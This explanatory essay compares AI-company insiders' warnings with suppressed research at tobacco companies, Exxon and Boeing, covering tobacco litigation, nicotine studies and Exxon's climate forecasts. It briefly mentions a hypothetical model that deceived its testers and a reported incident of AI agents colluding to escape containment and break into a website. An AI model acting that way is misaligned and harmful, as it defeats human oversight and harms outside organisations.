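# AI company insiders' warnings compared with suppressed research at tobacco companies, Exxon and Boeing

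## What is being compared, and how

Since 2020, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, have resigned in protest, signed public letters and disputed contracts that restricted what they could say. Many warn that the technology their employers are building is dangerous. Cigarette makers, the oil company Exxon and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing also employed people who understood a danger before the public did. The question is whether AI insiders are getting a hearing earlier than those predecessors did, or whether the people they address dismiss them in much the same ways.

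Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) have already used tobacco and oil as case studies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor of California requested. They added that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives or that AI will follow the same course. We now know that cigarettes cause cancer, that the planet warmed and that the Boeing aircraft crashed, but the gravest AI warnings have not yet been confirmed. Similarities in how people treat those who gave the warnings are therefore not evidence that the AI warnings are true.

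### The four cases

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the industry was in the business of selling it. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reprints the passage. The heads of tobacco companies each later told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* presents their testimony alongside Yeaman's words.

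Exxon's scientists warned their executives about global warming from at least 1977, but the company publicly cast doubt on the same science. Journalists found the scientists' memos in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the company's forecasts against later temperatures and judged 63 to 83% of them accurate.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out the findings of an 18-month investigation into the causes by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings, people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and Boeing either addressed those concerns inadequately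 or dismissed them.

The AI case is still under way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that his posts had drawn more than 100 million views, and that in late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development.

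### Warnings, suppressed science and contracts

An insider warning is a statement by a current or former employee that the employer's product or conduct is dangerous. It can be a resignation post that millions read or a remark to a manager. Suppressed industry science is research that a company did or paid for and then concealed, stopped or publicly contradicted.

A company can conceal research, stop it or publicly contradict it, and the evidence may be stronger for one of these acts than for another. In 1982 Exxon circulated a briefing, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, widely among its managers. The cover letter (Glaser, 1982) restricted the material to Exxon personnel but allowed them to draw on it in discussions with outsiders. Company scientists also published climate forecasts in peer-reviewed journals. InsideClimate News reported that Exxon cut back its carbon dioxide research towards the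 end of the 1980s and then promoted doubt about findings its own scientists had confirmed. Of the three charges against Exxon, concealment is therefore the weakest and public contradiction the best documented.

An insider warning comes from someone who wants others to act, while suppressed research may have no such person behind it. Glaser sent the briefing for information and guidance, and Yeaman wrote as a lawyer planning the industry's defence. Much of what the public now knows about tobacco and Exxon came from documents rather than from employees who chose to speak, whereas the AI case has so far depended largely on people who spoke under their own names. Looking for an Exxon counterpart to Coxon would therefore miss most of what happened at the company.

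*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives a standard definition of a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who reports its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to do something about them. Scholars at the time disagreed over whether complaints made inside the company count. Near and Miceli included them because nobody had shown that internal and external complaints work differently. The wider definition suits Boeing, where objections raised within the company are a large part of the case.

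In another respect their definition is too narrow for AI. It covers only wrongdoing, and a researcher may fear a product that breaks no law and no company rule. In this comparison, a whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing legal protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues made the same complaint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

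Contracts can stop a warning as well. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from disclosing a company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. The U.S. *Speak Out Act* (2022), which limits both kinds of clause in sexual assault and harassment disputes, defines them separately in similar terms.

Suppose a developer publishes a system card, its public report on a model's tests, abilities and risks, and the card states that the model deceived its testers in some trials. A former employee cites the card and writes that releasing the model was reckless. The post would break a non-disparagement agreement, but it would not break a confidentiality agreement because it reveals nothing private. If the same person instead sent a regulator an unpublished test result without comment, that would break the confidentiality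 agreement unless some law protected the disclosure, but it would not break the non-disparagement agreement because it contains no criticism. OpenAI's exit agreement contained both kinds of clause. It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, according to Kelsey Piper's 2024 reporting for Vox, which appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

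### Five steps from knowledge to change

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process. In their model an observer decides whether something is wrong and whether to report it; the organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. The cycle can repeat, for instance when an employee complains internally, gets nowhere and goes to the press. Their model concentrates on the employee and the organisation. Where a product endangers the public, what outsiders do matters too, and five steps cover the longer path:

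1. Someone inside the company knows of the danger.
2. Someone inside objects.
3. Outsiders learn what the insiders know.
4. Outsiders believe it.
5. Something binding changes, such as a law, a court judgment or an order that grounds an aircraft.

A warning can fail at any of these points, so "they ignored the insiders" can describe quite different events. Sometimes the company has little to ignore, because it never ran the test or has cut the research that would have produced the knowledge. Sometimes people know and keep quiet. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey that asked US federal employees what would matter most in deciding whether to report wrongdoing. About 80% put the chance that reporting would do some good among their top two considerations, and about 40% put protection from retaliation there. Government staff are not AI researchers, but the figures suggest that a sense of futility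 may keep at least as many people quiet as fear of retaliation does.

In the great majority of cases, employees who object tell someone within the organisation, according to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*. Complaints tend to reach the press or a government agency after the organisation has punished or discouraged internal reports. An internal objection that a manager dismisses has failed before any outsider could judge it, so it would be wrong to count it as a case of public disbelief.

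Disbelief is a separate problem. Near and Miceli describe an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. Some people will put the story down to sour grapes, some will call the flaws technicalities, and others will want an investigation. AI insiders meet a variant of the first response. Ghaffary reports that people have often dismissed dire predictions by the industry's leaders as a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Discounting a warning means giving it less weight because of who gives it, or how, and it can be justified. If an organisation may legitimately disregard a charge it believes to be frivolous or invalid, as Near and Miceli accept, then so may the public.

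Even a warning that people believe may change little. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking may be hazardous. Bommasani and colleagues report that the tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The fifth step can therefore formally succeed and still fall well short of what the danger requires. In the days after Coxon's posts, according to Ghaffary, one member of Congress called for a special session on AI and another declared an emergency, but neither statement bound any company.

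At step three, the danger and the company's knowledge of it can become public at very different times. Anyone who followed the medical literature could read about smoking and cancer in the 1950s. Yeaman's memo stayed private until Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took it and other documents, which then leaked to Congress. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (JAMA, 1995) analyzed such papers and traced research and comment on nicotine by company employees from 1962 to 1984. Step three concerns this inside knowledge, and so do the exposure lag (the time from documented knowledge inside a company to its disclosure) and the action lag (the time from disclosure to a binding change).

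### Measured harm, forecast and known defect

The insiders also had different kinds of knowledge. Tobacco insiders knew about measured harm. A 1954 American Cancer Society study counted deaths that had already happened and found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Researchers with no access to a cigarette company could gather such numbers, and by the 1950s they had statistical methods for arguing that the link was causal. Company documents also showed what the industry itself understood. Yeaman stated flatly in his memo that nicotine is addictive, but the lines saying that cigarettes cause lung cancer set out what he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would say. Frontline goes too far in treating those lines as his own admission, although elsewhere in the memo he did consider it very unlikely that research would show that cigarette smoke was not to blame.

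Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect* summarises the briefing that Glaser circulated. Exxon's scientists forecast that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would probably raise average temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming." Clear signs might not appear until 1995, or even 2020, so a sceptical executive could truthfully say that nobody had measured any damage.

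The forecast was still credible because it rested on physics that others could check. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and Supran and colleagues calculate the extra heating, in watts per square metre, as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old, or about 3.7 for a doubling. The resulting temperature rise is less certain, which is why the 1982 estimate is a range. Independent scientists built models on the same principles and got similar results. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as academic and government projections within the margin of uncertainty.

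Boeing employees knew of a defect in MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down. It was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. House committee staff also recorded that a Boeing test pilot had found a scenario involving a ten-second response to MCAS to be "catastrophic". Engineers could confirm the reliance on one sensor by examining the design, without forecasting anything. Outsiders had the opposite difficulty from the one they faced with climate, because the claim was simple but the drawings and test records that proved it were inside the company.

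Knowledge of an unsafe process is similar to knowledge of a faulty product, but somewhat weaker. *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the factors the investigators blamed. A rushed factory may produce sound aircraft for years, so an employee who reports the rush has shown that the risk is higher, but not yet that any aeroplane is faulty.

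### What an AI warning contains

AI warnings mix these kinds of knowledge, often within a few sentences. Coxon's resignation thread, which Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes at length, contains four claims that each need their own evidence: a forecast that AI could kill everyone within the decade, a charge that neither company is acting responsibly, an account of what colleagues say in private, and a reference to an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

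The forecast that AI could cause human extinction is the hardest warning to test. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy need not wait for observed harm, and point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. That prediction, like Exxon's, draws on well-tested physics. No similarly tested theory yet links training a more capable model to a probability of extinction. The estimates in circulation are personal judgements. Ghaffary reports that one Anthropic researcher put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and that Elon Musk put it at up to 20%, with no date. Such judgements can be well informed and may be right. But because outsiders cannot rerun them as climate scientists could rerun Exxon's models, they have to weigh the reasons behind each estimate and the record of the person who made it.

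Claims about conduct are closer to the Boeing case, and documents or other witnesses can confirm or refute them. Much of Coxon's charge, however, is another forecast. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, but he told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He also described frightened colleagues, and some employees at Anthropic echoed his account. Their testimony is evidence of what people in the industry believe, but those beliefs could still be mistaken.

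Reports of incidents are the easiest to check, because an intrusion leaves logs and a victim. They have also begun to move some risks out of the forecast category. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review, listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as risks with growing but still unclear evidence, separate from established harms such as scams. In September 2026 Ghaffary reported that OpenAI agents had worked together to escape their containment and break into another organisation's website. Someone can reject the forecast of extinction without doubting the break-in, because it takes a further argument to get from a break-in to extinction.

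## How tobacco companies kept their research secret

The evidence on lung cancer was already in the medical journals, so the cigarette companies could not keep the danger secret. But they could still dispute it in public and hide what their own scientists and lawyers thought about it.

### A joint public position

In mid-December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response to the cancer studies. They brought in John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that they would do better to support science than to shun it, because they could pay for research that kept the controversy going.

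On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that they believed their products did not injure health, accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, and would help pay for research into tobacco and health. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund this research.

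A board of scientific advisers decided on the council's ordinary grants, and many of the recipients did respectable work. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York explained in *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1996) that the companies also ran "special projects", which they chose on their lawyers' advice, without the scientific board. Liggett, one of the companies, told the court that special projects paid for research that members expected to help them in lawsuits or congressional hearings. PBS reprints part of a 1992 opinion in which Judge H. Lee Sarokin quoted a progress report on the projects. It listed tasks including refuting anti-smoking statements and collecting predictions that had not come true.

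Brown & Williamson staff described the strategy in a 1969 planning paper, *Smoking and Health Proposal*. "Doubt is our product," they wrote, since it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The companies only had to keep the question open, which they could do without proving that cigarettes were safe. The paper concerned publicity, and the staff professed to believe that a real scientific controversy existed, so it is better evidence of the method than of what they privately knew about cancer.

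### Research in lawyers' hands

Tobacco companies publicly called the evidence that smoking was harmful unproven. Further evidence from their own laboratories was a legal risk, because smokers who sued could demand the laboratories' files. According to Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*, from 1964 a Committee of Counsel made up of the companies' senior lawyers took charge of finding scientists who could do research and testify while appearing independent. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel about comments that seemed to show that company staff believed smoking was harmful.

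The lawyers also worked inside the companies. *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard's study of the industry's internal documents, found that the lawyers sounded out company scientists' beliefs, vetted in-house research and told scientists not to publish damaging results.

Involving lawyers in research gave tobacco companies an argument for keeping it secret. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential what it tells a lawyer to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. If a lawyer commissioned a study or received the report on it, the company could describe the study as part of its legal defence. When a plaintiff demanded the company's files, the company would list the report as privileged and withhold it. The plaintiff then had to challenge that claim without having read the report, and might have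 to do the same for hundreds of other documents.

The companies' claim to attorney-client privilege was partly sound. They faced lawsuits about disease, and their lawyers could hardly prepare without consulting scientists. McDermott, who represented R. J. Reynolds, cited the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision, which protects frank communication between a company's staff and its lawyers. But the protection depends on why the client and the lawyer are communicating. As Guardino points out, an ordinary company document does not become privileged because someone sends it through a lawyer.

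Even genuine legal advice loses protection if the client uses it to commit a crime or fraud. Plaintiffs relied on this exception in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a New Jersey case over some 1,500 documents about the special projects. A magistrate upheld the companies' claims, but in 1992 Sarokin overruled that decision and ordered the companies to produce documents. An appeals court reversed his order that September, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al* recounts. Without ruling out fraud, the appeals judges objected to the procedure because Sarokin had relied on evidence that was not before the magistrate and the companies had not had a proper chance to answer.

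Minnesota's courts adopted those safeguards when the state sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The state first had to present enough evidence of fraud to justify the exception, and the companies could then respond, partly in private. In July 1997, a special master appointed by the court began hearings on the companies' privilege claims. The Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master* found that the companies had misrepresented the health risks of smoking and had used their lawyers to do it. Later, in the federal case against the industry, the companies gave up many privilege claims voluntarily and lost others by court order. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* contains the documents they had tried to withhold.

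### Yeaman's memo and the 1994 testimony

In the 1963 memo in which he called nicotine addictive, Addison Yeaman also argued for more candour than the industry later showed. In the extracts that Frontline reprints, he hoped that the companies would stop repeating that the case against cigarettes was "not proven", and urged them to pay for large-scale research into lung cancer. He also suggested a voluntary warning on the packet, partly for legal reasons, since a smoker who had read it would find it harder to blame the seller. He added that he had no wish to be tarred and feathered, because he expected colleagues to object.

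The companies did not follow this advice. The committee preparing the Surgeon General's report had asked them for any relevant information, but the companies did not share what they knew about nicotine. In its 1964 report, the committee classified smoking as a habit, not an addiction.

In April 1994, Thomas Sandefur, who by then ran Brown & Williamson, and six other tobacco chief executives told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds argued that cigarettes did not meet the classic definitions of addiction because they do not intoxicate. The executives were more cautious about cancer, and most said that smoking "may" cause it or that nobody had proved the link. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard said he did not believe smoking caused cancer, and agreed that this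 isolated him from the entire scientific community.

The executives' defence rested on what "addictive" means. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* compares Philip Morris's public statements on addiction with its internal documents. In 1994 the company told a government advisory committee that addiction required intoxication, withdrawal symptoms and tolerance (needing more of the drug to get the same effect). Slides from 1995 suggest that some of its scientists did doubt that nicotine alone explained why people smoke. Each executive had also testified only to a belief, which is hard to disprove, and prosecutors never charged any of them with perjury. None of this explains why the companies had kept what they knew about nicotine from the Surgeon General's committee. Philip Morris had also tested two of its three criteria, withdrawal and tolerance, on rats more than ten years earlier.

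### DeNoble and Mele's rats

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine analogue, a chemical variant that would act on the brain like nicotine without harming the heart. To judge the candidates, DeNoble needed to measure nicotine's effects, and he recruited Paul Mele, a behavioural pharmacologist, to help. Colleagues outside the project were not supposed to know the details, and staff brought in the laboratory animals at night or very early in the morning. DeNoble described the experiments under oath in the federal case, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*.

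In the main experiment, DeNoble and Mele connected each rat to a pump that could inject a drug into its vein, and put it in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing and the other started the pump. A drug that makes a rat press the second lever more often, and keep pressing it, is called a reinforcer. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage the pressing, which made it hard to isolate the effect of nicotine. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by giving each dose over three to four seconds, instead of the 11 to 13 seconds used in earlier studies.

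The rats kept pressing for nicotine until the supply ended, and they pressed more often when the researchers reduced the dose. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not give themselves nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects elsewhere in the body, kept pressing. The researchers concluded that the rats were responding to nicotine's effects in the brain.

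They used about 18 rats and called nicotine a weak reinforcer because rats will work harder for cocaine or amphetamine. A weak reinforcer in rats is not necessarily weak in people, since alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. The test also does not establish addiction by itself. DeNoble made this point in memos to managers at the time, and in 1994 he told Congress that "you cannot prove addiction from a rat", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (1994). He considered the result a strong sign that more research was needed.

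Mele's experiment found that rats developed tolerance to nicotine. The drug disrupted their performance less as exposure continued, and it took higher doses to produce the original effect. In other tests, the researchers stopped the nicotine and saw no change in behaviour, and so no sign of withdrawal. They also found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, were more rewarding together than their separate effects would predict.

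Philip Morris treated these findings differently. It refused permission to publish the tolerance study and gave acetaldehyde a code name, E-44. DeNoble testified that the absence of withdrawal was the only result managers encouraged him to publish. A 1983 memo recommending his promotion supports this account, because in it his manager called that result the most important for the company and the industry. An outsider who read only what the company encouraged DeNoble to publish would have learned that nicotine did not meet one test for addiction, but not that it met another.

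In January 1983 the company allowed DeNoble to submit the paper on the main experiment to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it for the September issue. That summer his managers told him to withdraw it. DeNoble also briefed executives in New York. He testified that the briefing took place late in 1982, while the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994) gives the date as June 1983. One executive asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on rats pressing a lever. When the president of Philip Morris USA visited the laboratory in November 1983 and asked whether the results meant that nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

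On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager praised his work, then ordered him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. By the following week the cages, data and equipment were gone. The most likely reason is fear of litigation. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, would later have welcomed the paper in the lawsuit she filed in August 1983 against Philip Morris and two other companies. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence of suppression. In his testimony DeNoble recalled hearing that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation, but according to the 1994 newspaper account, his manager called the closure strictly a business decision.

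The closure also ended work on a promising analogue, 2'-methylnicotine. Other companies dropped possible improvements too. According to the Los Angeles Times, a former research manager at Liggett testified that the company had abandoned a catalyst meant to destroy cancer-causing compounds in smoke, because selling a safer cigarette would have been evidence against the ones it already sold. If he was right, the policy of casting doubt on the harms of smoking denied smokers a potentially safer cigarette as well as information.

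DeNoble and Mele had signed confidentiality agreements when they joined Philip Morris, and DeNoble's had no end date. The company kept paying them while they looked for other jobs. In 1985 it refused DeNoble permission to publish, but he and Mele presented some of their data at scientific meetings in 1986 anyway. After each meeting a company lawyer wrote to DeNoble about the breach, and the second letter threatened action. They had resubmitted the lever-pressing paper to *Psychopharmacology*, and now withdrew it a second time. Another paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had gone to press before they could stop it.

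The agreement held until 1994. Jack Henningfield, a government drug researcher who had known of the episode since 1983, told the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about it. Philip Morris then waived the men's secrecy obligations at the House subcommittee's request, and they testified on 28 April, two weeks after the chief executives did.

By then William Campbell, the company's chief executive, had told the subcommittee that the charge of suppression was false. His statement, in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, fairly pointed out that DeNoble had published two papers and five abstracts on related subjects, that the withdrawn manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive, and that other researchers had already reported that it was a reinforcer. These points limit what the public lost, but they do not answer the charge, because the company had made DeNoble withdraw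 an accepted paper and later threatened him over the same research. The journal's editor called such a withdrawal highly unusual, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired the subcommittee, thought that Philip Morris probably had no legal duty to publish, but he said it had a moral one.

### How the documents got out

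Merrell Williams, who took the Yeaman memo, began sorting papers at Brown & Williamson's law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, in 1988. The lawyers had gathered sensitive papers to protect them, and Williams secretly copied thousands of pages. The lawyer Richard Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, passed the documents to Congress. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of 4,000 pages from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts". Glantz, Bero and colleagues later analysed the contents in *The Cigarette Papers*. Brown & Williamson said the documents were stolen and sued the university to get them back, but lost.

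Glantz's group first published its analysis as a series in JAMA. The opening article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), reported that Brown & Williamson and its parent company had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive. It also reported that lawyers had steered scientists away from some lines of research, and argued that a company which doubted the danger would have had no reason to fear new studies. That argument goes a little far, since a company might believe its product safe and still worry about how a jury would read one bad result. Yeaman's memo is stronger evidence, because he was advising colleagues in private and had no reason to exaggerate the harm.

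The industry also targeted critics outside the companies, suing researchers and trying to cut off their funding, according to Landman and Glantz. Their main example is Glantz's own case, so he was writing about his opponents, but he and Landman drew on the industry's documents.

Jeffrey Wigand was a senior research executive at Brown & Williamson until it dismissed him in 1993, and he too had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that executives had long known that nicotine was addictive, and that some products contained additives that increased the risk of disease. CBS was not a party to the agreement, but it held the interview back that November because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break it.

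Wigand also testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. CBS broadcast the interview after the *Wall Street Journal* published that testimony in January 1996. In the interview, transcribed in the Congressional Record (1996), Wigand says he believes that Sandefur, his former boss, committed perjury by denying that nicotine was addictive.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking his agreement, and investigators working for the company compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on his private life and past. Company representatives offered it to journalists. The *Wall Street Journal* checked the dossier's main claims and reported in February 1996 that many of the serious ones were backed by scant or contradictory evidence. The company wanted people to discount Wigand's warning because of who he was. But discrediting him could not refute his central claim about nicotine, because the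 company's own documents supported it, including what Yeaman had written in 1963.

A few thousand leaked pages came from one company, and lawsuits by the states opened the other companies' files. In 1997, Liggett broke with the other manufacturers by admitting that smoking was addictive and agreeing to hand over documents. The Minnesota case alone forced the industry to produce more than 30 million pages. Plaintiffs no longer had to rely on a leak or on one witness's memory of what executives had known.

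### The settlement and the racketeering judgment

On 23 November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with the attorneys general of 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, to limit some kinds of marketing and to make documents public. In return the states dropped their claims for the cost of treating smokers. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the settlement also closed the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies.

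The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had jointly schemed to defraud the public and were likely to continue. In July 2004 the court sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence and found eleven executives and officers at the highest corporate level at fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

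The companies answered that the First Amendment protected their statements as opinions in a genuine scientific debate, and that the public had known the risks of smoking for decades. They also argued that they had changed. Philip Morris had publicly accepted in October 1999 that smoking was addictive, and the 1998 settlement already restricted much of the conduct at issue.

Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this defence in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She found that the companies had lied about addiction and the health effects of smoking, concealed evidence, destroyed documents and abused attorney-client privilege. She also found that they were likely to keep deceiving the public. Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements, to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", and not to re-create the research bodies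 that the settlement had closed. She could not make them give up past profits, because an appeals court had ruled that the law allowed only measures to prevent future violations.

Kessler left Liggett out of those orders because it had already broken with the other companies. The others appealed, and in May 2009 three appeals judges unanimously upheld the finding of fraud. The companies had again presented their statements as one side of a debate, though they had known the statements were false when they made them. *Compromise or Capitulation?* quotes the judges' reply that this was not a case of "accidental falsehoods or sincere attempts to persuade".

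## What Exxon's scientists forecast and what the company said

Philip Morris kept DeNoble's results from other scientists for years, whereas Exxon's researchers published many of their findings in journals, on a question that universities and government laboratories were also studying openly. The dispute about Exxon is mainly over how its executives and advertisements described the science that its own staff were helping to produce.

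### From Black's briefing to the research cuts

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed its Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. According to Supran and colleagues, one of his graphs, which a climate scientist had published four months earlier, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) dates the talk to 1978, probably because Black wrote it up that year. The paper adds that he stressed the shortcomings of existing climate models before he showed managers the results.

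In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's largest trade association, that burning fossil fuels could melt the ice cap and submerge New York, according to Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. From 1979 to 1983 the institute and several large oil companies, including Exxon and Mobil, ran a task force that monitored and shared climate research.

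Exxon also began to collect its own data in 1979, when it fitted the supertanker *Esso Atlantic* with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and in the surface water along the ship's route. The researchers wanted to know how much of the gas the oceans absorb, and how quickly, because the rest can stay in the air and warm the planet. The company paid for joint research with Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory. Exxon ended the tanker project in 1982, and its scientists turned to computer models.

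Their reports to managers included both warnings and caveats. In 1979 Exxon staff wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but that the models were very uncertain. A 1980 memo raised the possibility that Antarctic ice would melt and flood much of the US East Coast. A 1981 report said it had not been proven that rising carbon dioxide was a serious problem requiring immediate action. In 1984 Exxon scientist Henry Shaw showed a company conference that Exxon's forecast of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was close to the 1.5 to 4.5°C that leading research institutions expected.

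Exxon cut back this research during the 1980s. Oil prices collapsed in the middle of the decade, so ordinary cost-cutting may explain much of the decision, rather than a wish to stop learning about the climate. Company scientists kept publishing climate papers until at least 2014, whereas Philip Morris emptied DeNoble's laboratory within about a week.

### Testing the forecasts against the weather

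Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for forecasts of global temperature that stated how much extra heating the forecaster expected, or gave enough information to calculate it. They found such forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. These 12 documents contained 16 projections, because some gave separate curves for high, middle and low carbon dioxide levels. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

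The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from the year of the document to 2019, or to the last year of the forecast if that came sooner. They compared both warming per decade and warming per unit of extra heating. The second measure is fairer to a modeller who understood the climate but guessed wrongly how much fuel people would burn. The researchers called a projection accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

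For warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections passed (63%), or 10 of 12 (83%) if each graph or table counts only once. For warming per unit of heating, 75% passed under either way of counting. Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, while 18 projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C.

A forecast with a wide margin of error can pass such a test more easily than a precise one. Only three of the 12 graphs and tables had no error bars, and those three included both that failed on warming per decade. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated skill scores, which measure how much better a forecast did than assuming no change in temperature. Suppose the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.16°C. The forecast missed by 0.04°C and an assumption of no change would have missed by 0.20°C, so the skill score is 1 − 0.04/0.20,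 or 80%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

The 16 projections had an average skill score of 67% on warming per decade. Those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%, and the academic and government projections averaged 69%. Exxon's best projection, which its scientist Brian Flannery and the academic Martin Hoffert published in a 1985 US Department of Energy report, scored 99%. The least skilful was the one in Black's briefing, which overestimated the warming and scored −49% on the comparison by unit of heating.

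The 1982 briefing that Glaser circulated contains a projection that is easy to check by hand. On its curve, the world is 1.3°C warmer when the air contains 600 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide than when it contains 450. By the formula for extra heating, going from 450 to 600 ppm adds:

5.35 × ln(600/450) ≈ 1.54 watts per square metre

A doubling adds about 3.71 watts, so this step is about 42% of a doubling. If 42% of a doubling brings 1.3°C, a full doubling brings about 3.1°C, the top of the range Exxon's scientists gave in the same briefing. The projection scored 82% on warming per decade but only 37% on warming per unit of heating, and it narrowly failed the accuracy test. Exxon's planners had probably assumed too much warming per unit of heating, although their forecast was still much better than a forecast of no change.

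In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew what the climate effects of 600 ppm of CO2 rather than 450 would be, because "the models simply are not that good". Supran and colleagues contrast this with Exxon's 1982 estimate that the increase would cause 1.3°C of warming. Tillerson had a point about precision, since the low end of Exxon's range for a doubling of CO2 would give only about 0.5°C for the same increase. But both figures show warming, and no company scientist in the documents suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

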